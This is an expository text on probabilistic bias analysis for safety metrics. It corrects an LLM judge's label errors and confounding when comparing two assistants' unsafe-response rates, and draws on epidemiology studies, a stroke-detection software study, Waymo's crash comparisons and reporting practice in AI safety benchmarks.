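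An E-value computed from uncorrected labels can also mislead. The observed ratio of 1.71 has an E-value of 2.82. The shared correction raises the ratio to 6.0 and the E-value to 11.5, so the result looks far more resistant to confounding. With separate error rates for B, however, the ratio is 0.74, and A has no excess risk for a confounder to explain. Sampling error also makes the E-value of 11.5 uncertain. Even if the evaluators knew the shared error rates exactly, the two logs would be consistent with any ratio above about 2.1, which has an E-value of 3.6. The ratio has no upper limit because all of B's 70 flags could be false alarms.

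*Risk of Stroke Hospitalization After Infertility Treatment* (Sachdev, Yamada and colleagues, 2023) reports E-values for uncorrected results beside ratios corrected for misclassification, selection and confounding. The E-values therefore don't reflect how the corrections changed the results. For all strokes, the uncorrected hazard ratio was 1.66 and the E-value for its lower limit was 1.62, but the corrected ratio was 1.38, with an interval of 0.86 to 2.23, which includes 1. For strokes caused by bleeding, the corrections raised the ratio from 2.02 to 3.61.

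### The simulation step by step

The four cells don't show how likely each combination is. A probabilistic bias analysis takes this into account. The steps are:

1. Draw the bias parameters from their priors. For A and B these are two sensitivities, two specificities, the share of probing users in each log, and the effect of probing on risk. Draw related parameters together, such as the two specificities.
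2. Correct the labels. Apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to each assistant's observed rate with that round's error rates, then divide A's corrected rate by B's.
3. Divide the result by the confounding factor for that round.
4. Add sampling error, for example by multiplying the ratio by a random factor.
5. Store the result and repeat.
6. Summarize the stored results by their median and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, which form a 95 percent simulation interval.

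In one round, the computer might draw a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.95 for A, and 0.55 and 0.97 for B. The corrected rates are then 8.6 percent for A and 7.7 percent for B, a ratio of 1.12. If, in the same round, users probe in 35 percent of A's conversations and 12 percent of B's, and probing carries 2.5 times the risk, the confounding factor is 1.29, and dividing by it lowers the ratio to 0.87.

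In the fourth step, it is safer to redraw the number of flags in each log at the start of every round and run the redrawn rates through steps 2 and 3. Giving the random factor the spread of the conventional interval, 1.29 to 2.27, understates the role of chance when the labels need correcting. The standard error of B's observed rate is 0.8 percentage points, which is small compared with the rate itself, 7.0 percent. But if specificity is 0.94, subtracting the false alarms leaves only 1.0 point, and an error of 0.8 points is large compared with that. Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, accounted for chance by repeating their whole procedure on 1,000 resampled versions of their data.

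The median is a better summary than the mean because some rounds produce very large ratios. With equal error rates for A and B, the ratio before any correction for confounding is 3.5 at a specificity of 0.95, 6 at 0.94, 11 at 0.935 and 51 at 0.931. Over the same range, the difference between the two rates stays close to 6.4 percentage points, so the difference is worth summarizing too.

Sachdev and colleagues ran 500,000 rounds. Rounds beyond the first several thousand mostly smooth the percentiles and add no information about the bias parameters. Running the procedure both with and without sampling error is more informative, because the comparison shows how much a larger log could narrow the interval.

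### Why the order of the corrections matters

The simulation removes the biases in the reverse of the order in which they arose. Users first chose an assistant, and their choices brought more risky requests to A. The judge then labeled the resulting conversations, some of them incorrectly. Confounding changed how many conversations were truly unsafe, so the analyst has to correct the label error and recover the true unsafe rates before dividing by the confounding factor.

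Adjusting for confounding before label error changes the final ratio from 4.0 to 2.0. With equal error rates, dividing A's observed 12.0 percent by 1.5 gives 8.0 percent. Correcting that for label error gives 2.6 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for B. The ratio is lower because dividing first also shrinks A's false alarms, which made up about 5.5 of the 12 points and had almost nothing to do with who chose A.

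The order of the corrections doesn't matter if every correction is a multiplication or division. For example, if the judge never raised a false alarm, the analyst would correct for its misses by dividing each rate by the judge's sensitivity, and could do this before or after dividing by 1.5.

Studies often have a third bias, selection bias, because some cases never enter the data. *Estimating uncertainty in observational studies of associations between continuous variables*, which examines mercury exposure and children's test scores, follows Greenland's rule of correcting biases in the reverse of the order in which they arise. Confounding arises in the population, selection bias arises when only some of its members enter the study, and measurement error arises when researchers measure them. The paper therefore corrects measurement error first, then selection, then confounding.

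This rule fails if the selection depended on the label. Suppose the company stored all of A's conversations that the judge flagged but only half of those the judge passed. The stored log then has 120 flags among 560 conversations, or 21.4 percent. Because the judge labeled the conversations before the company decided which to store, the analyst should adjust for the selective storage first, which restores the 12.0 percent. Correcting the labels then gives 7.7 percent. If the analyst instead corrected the labels first, and then assumed that the company had stored every unsafe conversation and half of the safe ones, the result would be 11.0 percent.

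Sometimes the biases hardly interact. *Application of Probabilistic Multiple-Bias Analyses to a Cohort- and a Case-Control Study* reexamined the link between Pandemrix, a swine flu vaccine, and the sleep disorder narcolepsy. In a study of Finnish children, the rate ratio was 13.78. The simulation gave these medians:

| Correction | Rate ratio |
|---|---|
| Sampling error only | 12.67 |
| Errors in vaccination status | 12.57 |
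| Errors in diagnosis | 5.48 |
| Confounding by age | 17.7 |
| Confounding by medical risk group | 11.84 |
| Confounding by swine flu infection | 10.87 |
| All of them together | 6.06 |

Multiplying the five separate effects gives 6.1, almost exactly the combined result, so the order can't have mattered much here. The combined interval of 2.49 to 15.1 still excludes 1. Correcting only for age or only for diagnosis would have given a very different estimate of the effect.

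### Modelling all the biases at once

Analysts don't always know the order in which biases arose. Wijesuriya and colleagues instead use a method that handles all the biases together, record by record. The analyst specifies a model for each missing item given what the data do contain, and a computer fills in the missing items for every record. For A and B, with equal error rates and the same probing users as before, the steps would be:

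1. Fill in the true label. A flagged conversation is unsafe with probability 0.54 if it comes from A and 0.15 if it comes from B. For passed conversations, the probabilities are 0.014 and 0.002. On average, this makes about 77 of A's conversations and 13 of B's unsafe.
2. Fill in the user's intent, given the assistant and the true label. Users were probing in two thirds of A's unsafe conversations and a quarter of B's.
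3. Weight each record by the inverse of its probability of entering the data. Here the evaluators sampled at random, so the weights are equal.
4. Compare A with B among users of the same kind.

| | Unsafe with A | Unsafe with B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who probe | 51 of 400 (12.8%) | 3.2 of 100 (3.2%) | 4.0 |
| Other users | 26 of 600 (4.3%) | 9.6 of 900 (1.1%) | 4.0 |

The answer of 4.0 matches the serial method's answer when applied in the right order. To include uncertainty about the bias parameters, the analyst draws new values for them and repeats all four steps.

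The analyst no longer has to choose the order of the corrections but still has to decide which variables depend on which. If the model for intent in step 2 used the judge's flag in place of the true label, the error from correcting in the wrong order could return. The inputs are also harder to borrow, because step 1 uses predictive values, which an analyst would usually derive from sensitivity, specificity and the observed rate. Evaluators with a validation sample can estimate predictive values directly. *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* (Penning de Vries, van Smeden and Groenwold, 2020) uses such a sample to build weights that adjust for confounding and misclassification together.

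Wijesuriya and colleagues tested the joint method on 1,000 simulated studies of breastfeeding and childhood asthma, each with 2,000 children. Parents misreported both breastfeeding and asthma, some families dropped out, the study recruited only English speakers, and nobody recorded the mother's blood pressure. The true risk ratio was 0.51:

| Biases corrected | Risk ratio implied by the average estimate |
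|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Blood pressure | 0.73 |
| Misreported breastfeeding | 0.76 |
| Misreported asthma | 13.5 |
| Families who dropped out | 0.73 |
| English speakers only | 0.71 |
| All five | 0.50 |

In the simulation, correcting one bias at a time helped little or made the estimate worse. Correcting only for misreported asthma gave very unstable estimates and, on average, made a protective effect look harmful. The joint correction came close to the truth, but it used the correct account of how each bias arose, which a real analyst wouldn't have. When Wijesuriya and colleagues applied the methods to a real study of Australian children, the separate and joint corrections gave nearly the same results.

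### Simulation or a full Bayesian model

The simulation draws bias parameters from their priors without weighting the draws by how well they fit the data. Wu, Mertens and colleagues (2020), in *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States*, call such an analysis semi-Bayesian. They drew testing probabilities and test error rates 10,000 times and estimated that there had been 3 to 20 times as many infections as confirmed cases. A fully Bayesian analysis also uses the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each set of parameter values, to give less weight to values that make the data improbable.

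The difference is visible in B's log. Suppose the analyst assumes equal error rates, uses the prior from the calibration set, Beta(142, 10), for the judge's specificity, and keeps B's observed rate at 7.0 percent. B's corrected rate is then negative whenever specificity is below 0.93. The prior puts 38 percent of its weight there, so 38 percent of the rounds give an impossible rate.

Discarding the rounds with negative rates rules out specificities of 0.925 and 0.90 alike, though the data are much less compatible with 0.90. If B never gave an unsafe response, a judge with a specificity of 0.925 would flag 75 conversations on average, and 70 or fewer would not be unusual. A judge with a specificity of 0.90 would flag 100 on average, and 70 or fewer would be extremely unlikely. In a Bayesian model, 0.925 would remain plausible, paired with a true rate near zero for B, and 0.90 would be almost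 ruled out. Replacing negative rates with zero doesn't solve the problem either, because it makes the ratio of A's rate to B's infinite.

*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* lists three conditions under which the simulation has an approximately Bayesian interpretation. The analyst must add sampling error, the estimator must be close to the most precise one available, and the data must contain no information about the bias parameters. B's log does not meet the third condition because it puts a rough lower limit on specificity.

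Violating it often does little harm. MacLehose and Gustafson (2012), in *Is probabilistic bias analysis approximately Bayesian?*, compared the two approaches for studies that misclassify people's past exposures. The results could differ substantially, but mostly with unrealistic priors, and these cases were relatively easy to detect. Otherwise the approaches performed equally well. Kawabata, Major-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for bias due to outcome data missing not at random*, similarly conclude from earlier studies of confounding and misclassification that the simulation approximates the Bayesian analysis well if the prior covers only values that are plausible given the data. If the prior also covers implausible values, the simulation's intervals can be too wide or too narrow.

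Kawabata and colleagues then tested both approaches on simulated data in which people's outcomes influenced whether those outcomes were missing. The 95 percent intervals from standard methods contained the true effect only 7 to 48 percent of the time. With a reasonably accurate and precise prior, the simulation approach performed as well as the Bayesian analysis. With a very vague prior, the Bayesian analysis still removed most of the bias, but the simulation approach did no better than the standard methods. An analyst who widens a prior out of caution may therefore make the simulation approach less reliable.

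The simulation is easier to program and explain than a full Bayesian model, so it makes sense to start with it and count the impossible draws. If many draws are impossible, the analyst should revise the assumptions or fit the Bayesian model. The Bayesian model doesn't help with parameters the data contain no information about, such as how often users probe.

### Impossible draws in a study of stroke detection

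In *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, nearly all of the draws were impossible. The study tested software that looks for ischemic strokes, which result from a blocked artery, on 1,419 head scans from a Bulgarian hospital. A "positive" is therefore a stroke here. The software takes the place of the judge, and the trusted label is a diagnosis based on two radiologists' consensus, with later scans and the patient's progress where available:

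| | Diagnosis: stroke | Diagnosis: no stroke | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags | 119 | 2 | 121 |
| Software passes | 82 | 1,216 | 1,298 |
| Total | 201 | 1,218 | 1,419 |

If the diagnoses are all correct, the software's sensitivity is 59.2 percent (119 of 201). The researchers wanted to know how much errors in the diagnoses could change this figure. They assumed that the diagnosis had the same sensitivity, Se_R, and specificity, Sp_R, whether or not the software had flagged the scan. If T of the 121 flagged scans really show strokes, the expected number with a diagnosis of stroke is:

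119 = T · Se_R + (121 − T)(1 − Sp_R)

Solving for T gives the Rogan–Gladen correction again, applied to counts. Because T can't exceed 121, Se_R must be at least 119/121, or about 0.983, whatever the specificity. A less sensitive diagnosis would be expected to miss more than 2 strokes even if all 121 flags were right.

The researchers first tried a grid of nine combinations. The six with a diagnostic sensitivity of 0.95 or 0.97 produced negative counts. The other three, all with a sensitivity of 0.99, gave these results:

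| Specificity of the diagnosis | Software's corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | 72.8% |
| 0.99 | 63.1% |
| 0.999 | 59.6% |

The corrected sensitivity rises as the specificity of the radiologists' diagnosis falls, because more of the software's apparent misses are then diagnostic errors. The software found no stroke in 1,298 scans, but the radiologists diagnosed one in 82 of them. If they wrongly diagnosed a stroke in 3 percent of the healthy scans among those 1,298, about 38 of the 82 apparent misses would be the radiologists' errors.

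The simulation used a Beta(92, 8) prior for the sensitivity of the diagnosis, with a mean of 0.92, and a Beta(196, 4) prior for its specificity. Only 15 of 50,000 draws (0.03 percent) gave possible counts. This is about what the sensitivity prior implies, since it gives values above 0.983 a probability of 0.025 percent. The 15 draws had a median corrected sensitivity of 65.6 percent and an interval of 60.7 to 77.6 percent. Percentiles from so few draws mean little, and these draws all come from the extreme upper tail of a prior meant to describe what the researchers believed. They were right to report how many draws survived, call the simulation exploratory and rely on the grid instead.

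They also concluded that the diagnosis must have a sensitivity above about 0.983. This is too strong, because the algebra ignores sampling error in the observed counts. If all 121 flagged scans showed strokes, a diagnosis with a sensitivity of 0.97 would miss two or fewer of them 29 percent of the time. The probability falls to about 6 percent at a sensitivity of 0.95 and 0.3 percent at 0.92. The grid therefore discarded some combinations that fit the data, but the center of the prior does conflict with the data.

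One explanation is that the diagnoses were more accurate than the researchers expected. Another is that the assumption of independent errors is wrong. The radiologists and the software used the same scans, and a large, obvious stroke is easy for both to detect. The diagnoses could then be almost perfect on the strokes the software flagged and much worse on those it missed.

Under independence, every corrected figure was higher than the original 59.2 percent, but dependence of this kind could make the corrected figure lower. Suppose the diagnosis catches 99 percent of the strokes that the software flags and 84 percent of those that it passes, with no false alarms. There were then about 120 strokes among the flagged scans and 98 among the passed ones. The overall sensitivity of the diagnosis is still 0.92, the prior's mean, but the software's sensitivity is 55 percent.

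The later scans and clinical follow-up could catch some strokes that both the radiologists and the software missed at first, which would weaken the dependence. It's impossible to tell from the data how much dependence remained, partly because the researchers had only the consensus, not each radiologist's separate reading.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers involve the same combination of errors. Many human crashes never reach the records, and human drivers may drive in different places and conditions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its own comparison, covering 271.3 million miles through June 2026:

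| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury to federal regulators, while the figures for human drivers come from police reports. According to a national estimate, 32 percent of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported to the police. Police records therefore have a sensitivity of about 0.68 for these crashes, while Waymo's reports have a sensitivity close to 1. Waymo raises the human injury benchmark to account for this, and dividing by 0.68 increases it by 47 percent. Sampling error matters less, because Waymo's rate corresponds to about 182 crashes and its 95 percent interval extends only about 15 percent in either direction.

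Without the correction for underreporting, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74 percent. If half of human injury crashes went unreported, the reduction would be 87 percent. The published interval doesn't include this uncertainty, because the 32 percent underreporting estimate combines several sources and Waymo considers an interval for it hard to compute. Underreporting may also vary by city, so a national figure may not suit each one. The benchmarks for airbags and serious injuries aren't corrected for underreporting, so any missing human crashes would make those published reductions too small.

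The serious-injury figure has a different weakness because it rests on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If three of the unknown cases were also serious-injury crashes, the reduction would fall from 95 to 90 percent.

Minor crashes are much harder to compare. Waymo's page gives two figures from the same federal study, 60 and 69.7 percent, for the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported. Correcting for unreported crashes would multiply the human rate by 2.5 using the first figure and by 3.3 using the second. Waymo (2025) stopped showing results for police-reported crashes on the page because police data in California systematically leave out crashes with only property damage, but the results can still be downloaded.

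Inconsistent police reporting may also explain an odd result in a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, according to Streetsblog SF's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). The study found 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. In Waymo's own injury figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three cities, at 90 percent.

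To make driving conditions comparable, Waymo takes human crashes from the counties where it operates and keeps only those involving passenger vehicles on surface streets. It then weights each part of a city by how much Waymo's cars drive there. Location matters because the human injury rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles, rather than crashes, for both its own cars and human drivers. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would overstate Waymo's relative crash rate by a factor of 1.8.

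The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Suppose that human drivers did 10 percent of their miles late at night at five times the usual risk, and that Waymo did none. The confounding factor would then be 1.4. Together with the uncertainty about reporting, this gives four possible ratios of the human injury rate to Waymo's:

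| Unreported human injury crashes | No confounding by time of day | Confounding factor of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| None | 3.8 | 2.7 |

Both assumptions affect the size of Waymo's advantage but not its direction. The E-value is 10.7 with the correction for unreported crashes and 7.1 without it, so the result's apparent robustness to confounding again depends on how the analyst treats unreported crashes.

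*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an outside study, needs no mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types among driverless and human crashes. It allows for uncertainty about which crashes in either group the police would have recorded. This comparison can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

Waymo's cars also sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo argues that this can't explain much of its advantage, because the injury figures include people outside the car and because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

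Nobody has good data on how many miles people drive while drunk or distracted. This doesn't bias Waymo's comparison of its cars with the people now driving in the same places, since those people include drunk drivers. The missing data would matter to a city choosing between driverless taxis and sober professional drivers. Waymo knows of no public data on crashes and mileage for human taxi and ride-hailing drivers that would allow the same comparison.

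## Reporting the analysis and checking someone else's

Waymo publishes the crash rates and the 32 percent figure it used for unreported crashes, so anyone can recompute its advantage under a different assumption. A report on assistants A and B should also publish the numbers and assumptions readers need to recompute its result.

### What a reader needs to redo the analysis

In their 2014 guide to good practice, Lash and colleagues recommend that readers be able to trace an analysis from its aim through its formulas and assumed values to its result. For a safety metric, the report would need to include:

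- the quantity estimated, with the definition of "unsafe" and the set of conversations it covers
- the raw counts for each system: conversations judged, flagged and impossible to score
- the judge's model version and instructions
- the calibration table for each system, who labeled the cases and how the evaluators drew them
- the value or prior for every bias parameter, its source, and any reasonable alternatives the analyst rejected
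- the formulas, the order of the corrections and one calculation written out in full
- the result before and after each correction
- the code

Counts are more useful than rates. The judge's sensitivity on B was 0.50, which could mean it flagged 10 of 20 unsafe conversations or 100 of 200. The 95 percent interval is about 0.30 to 0.70 in the first case and 0.43 to 0.57 in the second.

Lash and colleagues also want analysts to report how many impossible draws a simulation discarded, and whether they changed the priors after seeing those draws. The report should cover every bias analysis the team ran, including those with uninteresting results, and every bias large enough to matter, whichever direction it shifts the result. For example, correcting A's rate only for false alarms gives 6.4 percent, but correcting for misses as well gives 7.7 percent.

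Safety evaluators often can't publish their prompts or conversations. Maple and colleagues, for example, withhold the attack prompts and code of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark but keep the evidence for authorized auditors. Under the 2014 guide, analysts whose data must stay private should at least rerun the analysis with credible values that others suggest and report the results in full. Counts and calibration tables don't reveal how to carry out an attack, so secrecy is a poor reason to omit them.

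### When a bias analysis is unnecessary

Lash and colleagues describe situations in which a bias analysis may not be worth the work, though they never advise against one outright. A report doesn't need one if it only describes its data, as in "the judge flagged 12 percent of conversations", or if it lists possible explanations for a result without choosing between them. An analysis may also add little if sampling error alone leaves the question open, as when one system gave 6 unsafe responses in 100 and another gave 2. These exemptions end when somebody uses the result to draw a firmer conclusion, for instance in regulation.

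At the other extreme, some associations are so large and consistent that bias cannot reasonably explain them. The guide's examples include smoking and lung cancer, where a bias analysis is still useful for answering people who deny the link.

Sensitivity analysis is essential when a report recommends an action and plausible biases could change the decision. Many pre-release evaluations meet both conditions. But the analysis can't fix a badly designed study or undo selective reporting. If evaluators tried five judges and published only the lowest unsafe rate, correcting that judge's errors would still leave readers without the other four rates.

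### Two reports of the same data

Here is how the evaluators might report their comparison of A and B:

> We estimated the share of each assistant's conversations that were unsafe under the definition in the appendix. The judge flagged 120 of 1,000 randomly sampled conversations with A and 70 of 1,000 with B, a difference of 5.0 points (95 percent interval 2.4 to 7.6). To measure the judge's errors, a human who saw neither its verdicts nor the assistants' names labeled 200 random conversations from each sample. For A, 13 of 24 flagged conversations and 2 of 176 passed ones were unsafe. For B, the counts were 10 of 14 and 10 of 186. Combining these labels with the judge's verdicts changes A's rate from 12.0 to 7.5 percent (4.5 to 10.5) and B's from 7.0 to 10.0 percent (6.4 to 13.6). The difference, A minus B, becomes −2.5 points (−7.2 to 2.2), so we can't say which assistant is less safe.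 These intervals treat the human labels as correct. Users chose their own assistant, and we don't know why. If they probed for unsafe output in 40 percent of A's conversations and 10 percent of B's, and probing tripled the risk, adjusting for it would lower the ratio of A's rate to B's from 0.75 to 0.50. Those three values are guesses. The appendix contains results for other values, the judge's instructions, the formulas and the code.

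The next version would look better in a press release:

> The judge agreed with human reviewers in 91.5 percent of cases. A sensitivity analysis for label error and confounding strengthened our finding that assistant A is six times as likely as assistant B to give an unsafe response. The E-value of 11.5 shows that this result is highly robust to unmeasured confounding.

Someone could write the second paragraph without a single arithmetic error, by applying the original calibration set to both assistants and leaving out the 400 newer labels. Each claim hides something that a reader could ask for:

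| Claim | What to ask for | What the answer would show |
|---|---|---|
| 91.5 percent agreement | Sensitivity and specificity on each assistant | The judge caught 87 percent of A's unsafe conversations in the labeled sample, but only half of B's |
| The correction strengthened the finding | The source of the error rates | One pair of rates, applied to both assistants |
| Six times as likely | The uncorrected ratio and the corrected interval | The uncorrected ratio was 1.71, and the corrected one has no upper limit |
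| An E-value of 11.5 | The E-value for the confidence limit | At most 3.6, even if the shared error rates were exactly right |

The quickest test is to try to recompute one corrected figure. A reader of the first paragraph can multiply 13/24 by 12 percent, add 2/176 times 88 percent, and get A's 7.5 percent. A reader of the second paragraph can't do this because it contains no counts.

### What went wrong in published analyses

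In *Bias Analysis Gone Bad*, Lash and colleagues examined three published bias analyses that fell short of good practice, one for each common type of bias: selection bias, confounding, and information bias, which includes misclassification. The information bias example was a study of antidepressants and breast cancer. Lash and colleagues don't accuse anyone of intending to mislead.

All three analyses lacked a clear bias model, a worked calculation and code, so readers could not follow how the researchers reached the corrected results. The researchers also chose the values for the bias parameters poorly and did little to find out how uncertain the bias was.

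A reviewer can look for all of these faults without access to the data. If the report has no worked calculation, the reviewer can put its counts into the standard formula and check whether they give the published result. Badly chosen values sometimes contradict the data. For example, a judge that is better than chance can't have a false alarm rate of 15 percent on a log in which it flagged 12 percent of conversations, unless sampling error explains the gap. If the values are consistent with the data, the reviewer should ask whether each one came from similar cases, and how the result changes if it is somewhat higher or lower.

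A reviewer can also check the width of the interval, because a bias analysis nearly always makes it wider. A's uncorrected interval was 10.0 to 14.0 percent. Putting those two limits into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a corrected interval of 5.1 to 10.3 percent, which is too narrow because it treats the judge's error rates as known exactly. Allowing for the small calibration set widens the interval to 2.4 to 13.0 percent. If a reviewer can reproduce the reported interval by putting the uncorrected limits into the formula, the analyst has made this mistake.

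### How often researchers do these analyses

*A systematic review of quantitative bias analysis applied to epidemiological research* (Petersen, Ranker and colleagues, 2021) found only 238 studies from 2006 to 2019 that applied the methods to real data, though the number grew over time. Misclassification was the most common subject (57 percent), followed by confounding (40 percent) and selection bias (17 percent). Most studies did not consider several biases together or allow for correlated errors. When studies gave a source for their bias parameters, it was more often the literature (48 percent) than a validation study of their own (29 percent).

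The analyses often had little influence on the conclusions. In 60 percent of them, the correction moved the estimate by more than 10 percent, but 63 percent of the investigators kept their original interpretation. If both figures cover the same studies, at least 23 percent had a change of that size and kept their interpretation. That can be reasonable. For example, a correction that lowers a ratio from 5 to 4 changes it by 20 percent, but the exposed group's risk is still far higher.

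Some methods need only a study's published numbers, so readers can apply them to other people's work. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative bias analysis methods for summary level epidemiologic data*, found 57 such methods, most of which use one fixed value for each parameter. Twenty-nine address confounding and 20 address misclassification, but only three handle several biases at once. Code or an online tool was available for 22. By 2014, Lash and colleagues thought that the lack of software was largely no longer an obstacle. They put more blame on journals, whose editors and reviewers often excuse a study's flaws if the authors acknowledge them in the discussion section.

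### Current reporting in AI safety

The MLCommons benchmark of October 2026 is an example of careful AI safety reporting today. Maple and colleagues publish their evaluator's error rates and the agreement among human reviewers, and they warn that language-model judges tend to flag safe responses. But their headline figures are still the raw shares of responses that the evaluator flagged, 11.08 percent for plain prompts and 18.65 percent for jailbreak prompts. They call the 7.57-point difference the resilience gap.

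The comparison is well protected against confounding, because the researchers made the jailbreak prompts from the plain ones and sent both kinds to the same systems. Label error is harder to rule out. The calibration responses were all answers to jailbreak prompts, so they don't measure how often the evaluator errs on answers to plain ones. A false alarm rate about eight points higher for jailbreak prompts would be enough to produce the whole gap. The true gap would be larger than 7.57 points if the evaluator's error rates were the same in both conditions, because equal error rates shrink the measured difference.

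Confounding could also affect the benchmark's finding that smaller models have a larger gap. The three smallest models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies an average close to zero for the five larger ones. Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too, such as their training data, and eight systems are too few to adjust for those differences. Maple and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

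Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues list several possible explanations, including real robustness, failure to understand the altered prompts, and errors by the evaluator. By the standard of the 2014 guide, a report that only lists possible explanations doesn't need a bias analysis, but a company that used the gap to choose a model would need one.

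*ScopeBench* and Waymo also publish corrected figures, though Waymo's interval leaves out the uncertainty in its correction. A reader of a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, can ask for the judge's error rates on that model, the corrected rate, and an interval that includes both sampling error and the uncertainty in the correction.

### When the interval includes the limit

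Suppose the company will release A only if fewer than 10 percent of its conversations are unsafe. The corrected estimate is 7.5 percent, with an interval from 4.5 to 10.5. Because the interval extends slightly above the limit, the company can't quite show that A is safe enough. Critics are much further from showing that A is too dangerous, since nearly all of the interval is below the limit. The decision therefore depends on who has the burden of proof, which should reflect how much worse it is to release an unsafe assistant than to hold back a safe one.

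The company should settle the exact rule before it sees the result. If it accepts a 5 percent risk of releasing an assistant whose rate is exactly at the limit, it needs only a one-sided upper bound on A's rate. That bound is 9.98 percent, so A passes. If the human had found one more unsafe conversation among the 176 passed ones, the bound would have been 10.6 percent and A would have failed.

When one label can reverse the decision, it is usually worth collecting more labels. About 65 percent of the variance in A's estimate comes from uncertainty about how many of the judge's flags are right. Humans can remove most of this uncertainty by reading the other 96 flagged conversations. If the share of correct flags stayed the same, the interval would shrink to between 5.5 and 9.5 percent, which is below the limit. A company that can't wait could release A to a small group of users and have humans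 label a random sample of the new conversations.

More labels won't help if the raters disagree about what "unsafe" means. With the two raters' labels for the original calibration set, A's corrected rate is 4.0 percent if a conversation counts as unsafe only when both raters say so, and 10.8 percent if one is enough. The company has to decide which definition its limit refers to.

A bias analysis can also show that the evidence is too weak to justify an expensive action. By the early 2000s, more than a dozen studies had linked electromagnetic fields in homes to childhood leukemia, with an interval of about 1.3 to 2.3 for the combined relative risk. Some groups called for costly measures such as moving power lines. A probabilistic bias analysis then gave intervals that could easily include no effect, as well as effects too large to fit the disease statistics. Lash and colleagues conclude that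 the combined estimate deserved less weight in the decision. The greater uncertainty favored leaving the power lines in place, but for an AI release it favors delay if the developer has to demonstrate safety.

### Whether the analysis gives false precision

Critics object that a formal analysis makes guesses look like measurements. The confounding factor of 1.5 for A and B depends on three numbers that nobody measured. A simulation could turn priors on those numbers into an interval reported to two decimal places, which readers might trust more than they should.

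But leaving the factor out amounts to guessing that it is exactly 1. Similarly, reporting 12.0 percent as A's unsafe rate assumes that the judge's errors cancel out. MacLehose, Ahern and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Importance of Making Assumptions in Bias Analysis* that even the E-value assumes that the confounder is present in the whole exposed group.

Researchers often describe a study's weaknesses in words rather than numbers, but this also relies on judgment. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) warns that such judgment is fallible and can be biased by conflicts of interest and by a preference for explaining results as real effects rather than systematic error.

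Greenland (2021), in *Dealing With the Inevitable Deficiencies of Bias Analysis—and All Analyses*, accepts much of the objection and applies it to conventional analyses too. He argues that no interval for a causal effect, with or without a bias analysis, validly assesses the uncertainty. Each interval is only an example of what follows from a set of assumptions, many of them questionable. Lash and colleagues similarly suggest introducing results with words such as "given the methods used and the assumptions of the analysis".

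A correction can make an estimate worse, even though the uncorrected figure also rests on a guess. Applying the same correction to A and B moved the ratio further from the value later obtained from human labels on both logs. A correction is worth making when there is better evidence for its values than for a bias of zero. The human labels from each log provide such evidence about the judge's errors. The evaluators have no such evidence about how often users probe, so a table of results under several assumed values would reflect what they know more accurately than a probability distribution.
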